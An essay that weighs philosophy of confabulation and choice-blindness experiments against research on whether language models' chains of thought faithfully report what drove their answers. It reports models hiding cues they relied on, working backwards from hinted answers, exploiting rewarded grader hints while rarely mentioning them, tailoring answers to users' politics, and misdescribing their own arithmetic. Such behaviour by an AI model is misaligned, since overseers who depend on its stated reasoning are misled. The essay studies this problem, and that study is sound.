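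These theories are sometimes correct, which makes the reports correct too. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials. The readers' reports of how these details affected their rating of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. But outsiders who predicted the effects from a short summary did just as well, at 0.98. The readers' reports of how the details affected how much they liked her correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects.

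Nisbett and Wilson argue that even an accurate report isn't evidence of introspection if an outsider could have done as well. That seems right, but it doesn't show that introspection was absent, because people often have sensible reasons, which an outsider may guess correctly. Their theory is better supported by the similar mistakes that the readers and the outsiders made. The readers' reports about liking were inaccurate, yet they correlated at 0.89 with the outsiders' answers.

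The stocking study also shows an effect on the group without showing which people were affected. Without a position effect, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair, so some of those who chose the rightmost pair would probably have chosen it anyway. In the detergent study, if a cue raises an answer's frequency from 10% to 20%, about half of the people who give that answer would have given it without the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation of their answer.

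Nisbett and Wilson accept that their subjects may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

### Professor Moody's grades

Sandis accepts that position influenced the choices but denies that this makes people's explanations false. He objects that Nisbett and Wilson switch between asking for people's operative reasons (which he calls "agential reasons") and asking what influenced them, although "why did you choose that pair?" could mean either. He illustrates the difference with a cow whose death is explained by mad cow disease, even though the disease isn't the cow's own reason for dying.

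His main example is Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect his grading. In one mood, a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian, while in another he might have found it imaginative. The mood helps to explain what Moody believes about the essay, why he treats those beliefs as reasons for a grade, and how much weight he gives them. But his reason for marking the essay down is that the reference is pedestrian, not that he is in a bad mood. If he says so, he gives his operative reason correctly, though he is wrong to think that he applies stable standards.

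Sandis treats the stockings in the same way. The position of a pair might explain why someone came to think it was smoother, and its supposed smoothness would be her operative reason. She would be right about her reason even if the pair was not smoother. Since the interviewers asked which pair was the best quality, "it's the best quality" was her answer, and her reason for it has to be something more specific, such as smoothness or sheerness.

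A causalist can accept all of this, because causalism doesn't imply that every cause of a judgement is a reason for it. Sandis himself defends such reports with a counterfactual. He says the reasons people give would be idle only if the hidden influence would have produced the same choice whatever they took their reasons to be.

Sandis thinks this does happen in some studies of moral judgement by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. People condemned harmless violations of taboos, offered one reason after another, gave each one up when the interviewer showed it was irrelevant, and rarely changed their minds. Sandis concludes that disgust caused their beliefs but wasn't their reason for holding them, and that they held them for no reason at all.

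He contrasts this with a marketing study from the 1950s in which housewives spent a few weeks trying three boxes of the same detergent, thinking they were different detergents. The women reported that the one in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They overwhelmingly praised the third. Here the packaging quite plausibly worked by changing what the women believed about the detergents, because they had weeks to form those beliefs before they reported a favourite.

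The stockings are a harder case. People may have chosen the last pair because it seemed sheerer, or they may have chosen it first and looked for a difference only when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson's results fit both accounts. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling (2018) finds it odd to suppose that people saw identical items as different from the start. She adds that even if they did act on apparent sheerness, they overstated its importance when explaining their choice.

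Keeling's first objection has some force, but an experiment could settle it. Researchers could have people rate the sheerness of every pair before choosing, or tell some of them that the pairs are identical. If those people still favoured the right-hand side, position could affect their choice without a false belief about sheerness. The objection about importance is weaker, because someone who gives her reason isn't claiming to explain her choice completely.

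Sandis's defence also works better for what people left out than for what they denied. People who said that position had no effect were making a claim about causes, and for at least some of them it was false. Sandis replies that we would need to know exactly what the interviewers asked. If people thought the question was whether position was one of their reasons, they were right to say no. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself.

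A person can report their reason correctly and still leave out what matters most to other people. Sandis describes Frank, who hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief is false, and Frank holds it because of a gender bias he doesn't know about. Arno's supposed speed is still Frank's operative reason, and Sandis thinks the distinction between that reason and the bias behind it can matter in law, for instance in deciding whether an act is a hate crime. But Maureen has good reason to want to know about the bias, and Frank wouldn't reveal it by honestly reporting his reason. The same interest underlies Barez and colleagues' demand that a model's explanation be complete.

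### Explaining a choice one never made

Sandis can defend the stocking buyers because they had chosen the pair they were explaining. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to ask people about choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The experimenter also asked for reasons in three trials without a swap.

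People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed swaps more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out people simply being afraid to say that something odd was going on.

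Three raters who didn't know which trials were swapped then compared the explanations. They found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence between swapped and normal trials. The two sets also didn't differ in length, amount of laughter, or how often people could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. This time the researchers counted words, pauses and expressions of uncertainty in 228 explanations from normal trials and 163 from undetected swaps. The experimenter encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer explanations revealed more.

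In these longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives when describing a face they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared when the researchers checked the explanations from 2005. They made about fifty comparisons, so chance alone would produce two or three significant differences. The explanations may have differed in other ways, but these results give little basis for recognising a made-up reason by how it sounds.

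What people said is more informative than how they said it. Suppose, combining two examples from the 2005 paper, that someone chooses a smiling blonde woman and receives a picture of a solemn woman with dark hair:

| Explanation | Could it be the reason for the original choice? | Does it fit the face in the person's hand? |
|---|---|---|
| "She has dark hair" | No | Yes |
| "She was smiling" | Yes | No |
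| "She has nice eyes" | Yes | Yes |

Someone who gives the first explanation can't be reporting why he chose the blonde woman. He didn't choose her in the mistaken belief that she had dark hair, and he didn't choose the dark-haired woman. In the stockings case, a false belief about sheerness could have led to the choice, but here the feature he mentions belongs to a face he rejected. This holds whether or not reasons are causes, because non-causalists also accept that someone can't have chosen for a reason if he didn't make the choice.

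Sandis agrees that the people in these experiments were confabulating, by which he means making up reasons they didn't have. He suggests that they may have had no reason for their choice, assumed they must have had one, and made one up. That may be true of some, but it doesn't fit the person who says "she was smiling" about a solemn face. That person seems to remember a reason for the original choice and apply it to the wrong picture. Someone who mentions nice eyes may also have chosen the first face for its eyes and be wrong only about which face it was. An undetected swap therefore doesn't show that every part of the explanation is false.

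### Could the reason fit a present preference?

The person holding the picture of the dark-haired woman may now prefer her, even if he didn't a few seconds ago. "I chose her because she has dark hair" would still be false, but "I like her because she has dark hair" could be true. The card trick would then play the same role as position in the stocking case. It would explain why he began to look for good points in her face, and her dark hair could be his reason for liking her. Sandis's defence would therefore succeed for the preference, although it fails for the choice.

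A causalist would also require that her dark hair help sustain the preference. A doxastic theory would require only that he take her hair to be a good reason for it. If he has no new preference and is only explaining the choice he thinks he made, neither condition holds, though dark hair might still be a good reason to like someone's looks.

There is some evidence that preferences do change. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then had the shoppers sample their supposed choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A shopper who has just tasted the grapefruit jam could be accurately describing what she likes about it, but the experiment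 doesn't show that she has come to prefer it.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect action. This mistake about what they had chosen changed their preferences afterwards.

Keeling discusses a similar 2012 experiment on moral opinions, in which Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate their agreement with moral statements and then secretly reversed two of them. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own position. Two people who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent went on to defend the opposite view, one by saying that innocents should never be hurt. That is a serious consideration in favour of the view, regardless of how the person came to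 defend it.

The researchers describe choice blindness as a real change of attitude. Keeling replies that even if the attitude does change, the participants are mistaken about why they have the new one. They are mistaken about how it came about, since they leave out the swap. But Moody leaves out his mood too, and he can still be right about his operative reason. The participants are right about theirs if the new attitude now rests on the consideration they gave. One could test this by persuading them that the consideration is a bad one and seeing whether they keep the attitude.

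### Why people don't answer "no reason"

If people sometimes have no reason to report, we need to explain why they don't just say so. Keeling argues that they want to have met a rational obligation, as distinct from a moral one, to explain their attitudes by their operative reasons and to know that the explanation is true. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow should be able to say that the forecast predicts rain. "I tend to trust authority figures" might also be true, but we don't expect that kind of answer from her. We also expect someone who prefers an expensive yogurt to talk about its flavour, even if the real explanation is that the advertising made it look sophisticated.

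Keeling thinks this desire distorts how people treat evidence about themselves when they have no operative reason to give. She borrows this mechanism from Alfred Mele's account of self-deception, in which wanting something to be true makes the evidence for it more vivid and easier to remember. The stocking buyer notices that sheerness would be a good reason for her choice, but overlooks that she doesn't remember comparing the pairs for sheerness and that they still look the same to her.

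This explains why people in these experiments tend to cite reasons and not, say, their upbringing, and why they make up reasons even when nobody is listening. Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants in some of their studies that no one would read what they wrote. The participants still confabulated, which a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of an experimenter can't explain.

Keeling also claims that people wrongly credit themselves with reasons more readily than they wrongly credit others. If true, this would be a problem for Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves and others by the same kind of inference. But she acknowledges that nobody has tested the claim directly. In one study she relies on, people described a recent conflict with someone close to them. They gave more reasons when explaining their own behaviour, while observers gave more background causes.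 We would expect this result if people often know their own reasons, so it doesn't show that a wish to have reasons makes people wrongly credit themselves with them.

The wording of the question could also explain part of the pattern. In a choice-blindness study on political attitudes, the researchers asked participants to "discuss and justify" their answers, and people asked for a justification will naturally give one. Keeling replies that in the study of conflicts, the people involved and the observers presumably heard the same question but answered it differently. This makes wording less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether people want to meet an obligation or are simply in the habit of answering "why?" with a reason.

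Keeling's account fits the results with the faces well. Whether a person chose the face or wrongly thinks he did, he wants to explain the choice by a good reason, so it isn't surprising that the explanations sound alike in both cases. But someone who does have an operative reason can meet the obligation to explain her choice by stating that reason, so the same desire would lead her to tell the truth. Johansson and colleagues could identify some explanations as false only because they knew which face the person had chosen.

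## Experiments that plant a cue in the question

Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person had really chosen, so they could show that some explanations of the choice were false. Researchers who plant a cue in a question have a similar advantage over those who edit a chain of thought. Before they read the model's reasoning, they know one thing that changed its answer, and they only have to check whether the reasoning mentions it.

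### Counting only the answers that switch

In full, the biasing-feature test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different answer, add a cue that favours it, and ask again.
3. Set aside every question on which the model doesn't switch to the cued answer.
4. Read the chain of thought for each remaining question, usually with a second language model as judge, and count it as faithful if and only if it acknowledges the cue.

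Suppose researchers add cues to 500 questions, the model switches to the cued answer on 120 of them, and 30 of those 120 chains of thought acknowledge the cue. The model then scores 25%. The other 380 questions don't count, because nothing indicates that the cue affected the model's answers to them.

Researchers still score models this way. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version with two precautions. The cue always favours a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly, so a switch is unlikely to be the model correcting its own mistake. The questions are also open-ended, because a model choosing among a few options could pick the cued one by chance.

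The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. When the order led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the order.

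In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Could the cue have been a reason?

The test assumes that a statement of the reasons for an answer should mention everything the answer depends on. *State over Tokens* (2025), for example, counts reasoning text as unfaithful if it omits critical factors that affected the answer. Sandis rejected the same assumption about people whose choice of stockings depended on the stockings' position. Whether the assumption is reasonable for a model seems to depend on the cue.

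If a Stanford professor of chemistry thinks the answer is B, that is evidence for B, and someone who relied on it could give it as a reason. An answer key is better evidence. The order of the options isn't evidence, because an option's position has no bearing on whether it is true. A model that favours the first option could give its reasons correctly without mentioning the order, just as Ana could explain her hoovering without mentioning her upbringing.

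Some cues are harder to classify as reasons. If the correct option has been B in every earlier example, that is some evidence that the next will be B, and a student who noticed the pattern could cite it. So option order could have been a reason in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, though a poor one. A message that an automatic grader expects B is a reason to write "B" even for someone who believes the answer is C. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following such hints earned a reward. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This omission looks more serious, because the hint was a good reason for a model pursuing the reward.

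### Results on newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six categories of cue, using 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains for the 10,276 switched answers as acknowledging the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his judge's definition of acknowledgement may have been broader. The score therefore depends on the model, the cue and the judge, so the 25% and 39% from 2025 are not fixed facts about how openly models reason.

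For some cues, the choice of judge made a large difference. Young also used a method that first searched each chain for phrases such as "the professor said". A chain with a matching phrase counted as acknowledging the cue, and three other language models judged only the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 instead decided for every chain whether it depended on the cue to reach its answer.

| Cue | Could it be a reason to believe the answer? | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
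|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | Yes | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave it before | Weakly | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags label it as the answer key | Yes | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects it | Yes, and a reason to give it anyway | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the key without authorisation | Yes | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(Young left option order out of this comparison, because it produced only 186 switches and gave the phrase search nothing to look for.)

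The professor is the most acknowledged cue by one method and the second least by the other, probably because models nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued for the answer on other grounds. A judge who wants to see the chain depend on the cue will call such a chain unfaithful, even though the model considered the cue openly. The judge may be right if the other grounds wouldn't have convinced the model on their own, but nobody can tell from the chain whether they would have.

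By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning chains mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the cue's influence but suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. But the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies briefly with its chosen option isn't necessarily hiding anything.

The most recent large study separates mentioning a cue from stating a decision to act on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave information about a user's preferences to 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the question is how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows the user's political leanings. The cue appears either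 in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. It is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

A chain of thought counts only if it states an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models stated this intention more often when the cue came in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also stated it more often for plain summaries than for raw material.

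The user's politics are not evidence about what the board should do, but they could give the model a reason to say something the user will like. If the model intends to please the user and doesn't write that down, it has left out a reason it acted on. But reading someone's emails might instead make one side's arguments seem stronger to the model, much as Professor Moody's mood affects what he finds pedestrian in an essay. The model would then have no such intention to report. This second explanation seems more likely when the model reads raw emails than when it is told the preference plainly. That would fit the results, but so would a model that tailors its answers without saying so.

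Some of these answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence. Each issue had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, depending on how the model received the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model had taken a firm position without a cue. They don't claim to have shown that the cue caused each answer.

### Leaving something out and saying something false

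Some chains that Zaman and Srivastava print as examples show why it matters whether an explanation is incomplete or false.

One question asks which elements lie to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table. Without a cue, the model wrote that metals do, and chose "metals". The researchers then marked the correct options in a few worked examples with black squares, and marked "nonmetals and gases" the same way in this question. The model now wrote that the elements to the right of the line are nonmetals and chose the marked option, without mentioning the squares. Its statement about the line is true and supports the answer. If the squares led the model to recall the periodic table correctly, and that recollection then determined the answer, the chain of thought gives the model's reason and omits only a background cause.

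Another question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The model first answered "closed", which is correct. When metadata tags in the prompt gave "open" as the answer, it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. This argument depends on a play on words, and it seems more likely that the model produced it to justify "open" than that the argument led the model to that answer.

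Barez and colleagues describe a case with better evidence of working backwards. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal states indicated that it had chosen 0.8 to reach 4. The model therefore did more than omit the hint, since it presented 0.8 as a result it had worked out.

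Barez and colleagues distinguish these failures. They call reasoning biased by a cue "actively misleading", because it asserts a decision process the model didn't use, and they call a chain that hides a memorised shortcut "lossy, not false". But a missing cue doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred, so the periodic table chain and the trigonometry chain would get the same score.

They reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous, even if tests of this kind overstate it. That is a good reason to be cautious about models, but it doesn't make an unmentioned cue better evidence that the stated reasons are false. Barez and colleagues' demand for completeness is a stronger argument, because a reader who doesn't know about the squares will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without them.

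### Other tests on the same chains

Zaman and Srivastava ran the cue test on three small models, with the professor, the metadata tags and the black squares as cues. When a model switched its answer, its chain of thought failed to acknowledge the cue at least 80% of the time, and nearly always failed to when the cue was the tags or the squares. Two larger models did somewhat better on one set of questions, where the share of chains that failed to acknowledge the cue fell as low as 65%.

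The judge they used was unreliable on individual chains. They labelled 100 chains by hand, and the judge agreed with 80% of the labels, but the error rates they report imply that they found acknowledgements in 16 chains and the judge found them in 14, with only 5 chains in common. The errors nearly cancel out, so the overall rate may still be about right.

They then gave the flagged chains two other tests. One was the variant of truncation that replaces the whole chain with three dots. The other uses further training to make the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and counts the chain as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain. The results varied enormously:

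| Model, question set and cue | Flagged chains that pass |
|---|---|
| Three dots: Qwen-3-32B, school science, black squares | 47 of 65 |
| Three dots: Gemma-3-4B, yes-or-no questions, professor | 0 of 83 |
| Unlearning: Llama-3.2-3B, school science, professor | 32 of 34 |
| Unlearning: Gemma-3-4B, yes-or-no questions, professor | 0 of 83 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that chains which fail the cue test are often faithful by other measures. This is true, but it doesn't show that the cue test was wrong about those chains. The dots test measures whether the answer depends on the text, and unlearning measures whether it depends on what the model has stored about the steps. Neither checks whether the text leaves anything out, and an answer could depend heavily on a chain and also on a cue the chain doesn't mention, such as a professor's opinion.

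The unlearning results also depend on how strongly researchers make the model unlearn. When Zaman and Srivastava tested settings for Gemma on one set of questions, doubling the learning rate raised the share of "faithful" chains from 27% to 80%. The model also changed its answers to 11.4% of other questions, up from 3.5%. They sensibly chose settings that limited this side effect, but the share of chains counted as faithful partly reflects that choice.

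### Asking the same question many times

If a model leaves out the cue because any explanation has to be selective, it might mention the cue on another attempt. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each question 128 times, with some randomness in the output. Let $n$ be the number of attempts that give the cued answer and $c$ the number of those that acknowledge the cue. They define

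$$\text{faithful@}k = \text{average over questions of}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all fail to acknowledge the cue, so the score is the probability that at least one of them acknowledges it. If 100 attempts give the cued answer and 10 of them acknowledge the cue, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84.

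With the professor as the cue, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata tags or black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor cue to mean that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness, and they take the flat scores as a sign of actual unfaithfulness.

The rise is weak evidence, because the formula guarantees it whenever some attempts acknowledge the cue and others don't. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the measure would have been uninformative if it had grown equally for every cue. But they also argue that randomly occurring faithfulness wouldn't produce the steady increase. In the example above, though, a model could acknowledge the cue purely at random on a tenth of its attempts and still go from 0.10 to 0.84.

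The flat lines may also reflect little more than how rarely the model mentioned those cues. If it had a 0.4% chance of acknowledging the tags on each attempt, it would do so at least once in 16 attempts only about 6% of the time. The line would look almost the same if the model could never acknowledge them, so the flat lines don't support the claim that the type of cue determines whether the model can give a faithful explanation at all.

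The judge's mistakes also make the high score harder to interpret. Its error rates imply that it wrongly found an acknowledgement in about 11% of the chains without one. If these mistakes were independent, a model that never acknowledged the professor would still score about 0.84 at $k = 16$. They probably aren't independent, and they would be less common for cues that the chains don't mention at all. But someone would need to check the 0.9 with a better judge before relying on it.

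Zaman and Srivastava also argue that much of the apparent unfaithfulness arises because tight token limits leave the model too little room to mention everything. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it gave the model more attempts, not more tokens per attempt. Moreover, Chen and colleagues found that chains that left out the cue were longer than chains that acknowledged it.

Even a reliable score wouldn't show what happened in the attempts that don't mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava describe two possibilities. The cue may shape the reasoning every time but be mentioned only sometimes, or the model may be faithful only on some attempts. A third possibility is that some attempts would have produced the cued answer without the cue, since the model's answers vary anyway, so those chains have no effect of the cue to report.

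### Influence through reasoning that never names the cue

When a cue changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the cue may have acted through the chain or bypassed it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought. Its main example of unfaithfulness is a misleading hint that changes the answer but barely changes the chain, which doesn't mention the hint. But a cue can also change the chain without appearing in it, as the black squares did, and then this criterion and the cue test may give different results.

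Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate the two routes. Let $x$ be the plain question, $x_h$ the question with the cue, $c$ the chain that the model writes for the plain question and $c_h$ the chain that it writes for the cued one. If $p_h$ is the probability of the cued answer, the two effects are averages over questions of

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

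Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 10% when the model sees the plain question and the chain it wrote for that question. If adding the cue while keeping that chain raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the plain question but substituting the chain written under the cue raises the probability from 10% to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points.

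They applied this to chains that don't mention the cue. With the professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Their explanation is that the tags reveal the answer, which encourages the model to justify it afterwards, whereas the squares are subtler, so the answer depends more on the reasoning.

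These results show that the text can affect the answer without naming the cue. How much they show about reasoning is less clear, because the chains printed as examples end with a sentence stating the answer. If that sentence stayed in the text, a model that saw "So, the answer is: A" would probably answer A whatever came before it, and this would count as an indirect effect.

Macar and colleagues largely avoid this problem by measuring the effect at each point in the chain. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's opinion raised a small reasoning model's probability of giving the cued answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain that ended in the cued answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the professor's opinion, followed by the first sentence of that chain, then the first two sentences, and so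 on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

The model became more likely to give the cued answer as the chain got longer, usually gradually and with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hidden cue biases a series of small decisions about which facts to recall, how to present them and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

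They found something similar when another model decided whether to interview job applicants. Changing only the applicant's name, which suggested a gender and an ethnicity, affected which points the model tended to make about the same CV. Some points, such as that the applicant was overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. In such a case, overqualification could be the model's operative reason and the name a background cause, like the bias that led Frank to believe Arno typed faster, but the applicant would still want to know about the name.

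Nudged reasoning fits the idea of a background cause well, because the cue affects which considerations seem relevant, and those considerations then lead to the answer. But the cue also acts through the text when a model works backwards from an answer. The trigonometry chain, with its convenient 0.8, would lead a reader to 4 without the hint. An argument built to support a conclusion might also become more convincing with each sentence. So measuring how much of the cue's influence passes through the text can't distinguish a model that reached its answer through the text from one that wrote the text to fit an answer it already had.

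### Do models mention the cues that they treat as reasons?

The differences between cues suggest that models may mention a cue when they treat it as a reason, but not when it only affects how they see the question. This is an inference from Zaman and Srivastava's results, which they don't propose themselves. It would explain why, over repeated attempts, models mentioned the professor but not the black squares. Their own explanation is that the professor's opinion may trigger sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to people, and that models treat an explicit recommendation from a human as worth acknowledging, unlike tags and squares.

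The two explanations are similar, since treating an opinion as worth acknowledging might just be treating it as a reason. They would differ if the model mentioned the professor out of something like politeness, without relying on the opinion.

If the hypothesis were right, it would partly reverse how Zaman and Srivastava interpret the scores. They regard a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor as merely incomplete, and one that doesn't mention the squares as closer to unfaithful. But if the professor's opinion was one of the model's reasons, a chain that didn't mention it left out a reason, while a chain that didn't mention the squares may have left out only a background cause.

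The metadata tags are a serious problem for the hypothesis. An answer key is better evidence than a professor's opinion, and Gemma-3-4B was more influenced by it. On one set of 2,376 questions, the model switched its answer 2,282 times for the tags, 1,427 for the professor and 69 for the squares, but it acknowledged the tags in only 10 of the 2,282 cases. The direct effect was also generally the larger one for this cue, so the tags don't seem to have worked mainly by changing how the model weighed other considerations.

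The model may have relied on the key as evidence and then written a different argument. If so, it left out the reason it acted on, and the cue test correctly classifies it as unfaithful. Alternatively, the tags may simply have made the model more likely to produce that answer, as learning the words "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to say "Tide". The key would then have been a good reason for the answer, but the model wouldn't have used it as a reason. The hypothesis can be true only if the second explanation is correct, and the results don't favour that explanation over the first.

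The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Qwen-3-32B, the only model in Zaman and Srivastava's study that ran in a reasoning mode, acknowledged all three kinds of cue more often over repeated attempts, though the professor most of all. In Young's study, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found more acknowledgement of the answer-key tags than of the professor. Young divides the cues differently, into those that exert social pressure, which his models acknowledged least by that judge's count, and those that involve breaking rules, which they acknowledged most. The phrase search doesn't support his division, because by its count the models acknowledged the professor most.

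A more direct experiment would discredit the cue, for example by telling the model that this professor is usually wrong about the subject or that the answer key belongs to a different exam. A model that had been using the cue as evidence should then mostly stop switching to the cued answer. If the model kept switching just as often, the cue would probably be influencing the answer in some other way, and the cue's absence from the chain of thought would be weaker evidence that the model had left out one of its reasons.

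## Which rationalizations the tests would misclassify

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasons against which to check their tests. But in an invented case, we can decide what went on inside the model and then work out what result a test would give. Four of the five cases below are invented, and the other comes from an experiment.

Whether a test makes a mistake depends partly on what an operative reason is. Four accounts of basing give different answers:

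- Causal: the consideration helped to produce or sustain the answer by the right kind of route.
- Counterfactual: it did so, or it would have done so if the actual causes had been missing (Swain's theory).
- Doxastic: the model takes the consideration to be a good reason for this answer.
- Context-placing: the consideration makes the best sense of the answer, given everything else the model says and does (the view of Tanney and D'Oro).

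Only the causal account requires an operative reason to be a cause, so the other three are non-causalist. Suppose that a language model can accept a consideration as a reason, meaning it stands by the consideration when challenged and relies on it in other cases.

### A sound reason for a settled answer

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and writes "91 = 7 × 13, so no", but its answer comes only from having memorised that 91 isn't prime. It would have answered "no" without writing anything. The model still treats factorisations as reasons. It has memorised nothing about 119 or 133, and it answers that neither is prime once it has found that 7 divides them.

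The truncation test counts this chain of thought as unfaithful. A causalist would agree, because the factorisation didn't cause the answer. Swain would disagree, because if the model had lacked the memory but had still written the same factorisation and given the same answer, the factorisation would have caused the answer, as it does for 119. A doxastic theorist would also disagree, because the model takes the factorisation to be a good reason for its answer. So would Tanney and D'Oro, because nothing else the model says or does makes better sense of the answer. The test is therefore wrong about this chain only if reasons needn't be causes.

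Models often seem to settle on an answer before they write. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to read models' internal states before any reasoning was written, and concluded that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer in advance. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to prevent this by penalising unfaithful reasoning. The models complied on the surface, but their answers were often still causally independent of what they wrote. A doxastic theorist would instead want to know whether the models accepted the reasons they gave.

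An answer that comes before the reasoning may also depend on it in a weaker way. In a comment under *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors suggests that a model may start with a hunch and use its reasoning to confirm it. The reasoning might change the answer on only 1–10% of similar problems, but it would still have a function on the rest. Similarly, the trial evidence would have kept Judy the juror's belief in place if the defendant had shaved off his moustache. A researcher who truncated the chain for 91 alone would see no effect, and would have to test many similar numbers to find one.

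The reason for an answer can also change while the answer stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who thinks that great poets are always revolutionaries, and who concludes from Pablo Neruda's revolutionary politics that he was a great poet. By the time she sees that this argument is invalid, she has learned that Neruda won the Nobel Prize, which she takes to be a mark of great poets, so she never stops believing that he was great. A model might similarly take its answer from memory at first and then come to rely on the factorisation it has just written. If so, even a causalist should count the factorisation as a reason, but a test that compares only final answers would miss it.

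No account justifies a model's misreporting its own procedure. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues treat shortcuts like this as a failure of completeness. That seems too generous, because "I carried the 1" is a claim about what the model did, whereas "6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5" would be a reason for the answer however the model found it. Similarly, if a model had memorised its answer, "91 = 7 × 13" might still be a reason for it, but "I tried 7 and it divided exactly" would be false.

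### Two good reasons, one of them deleted

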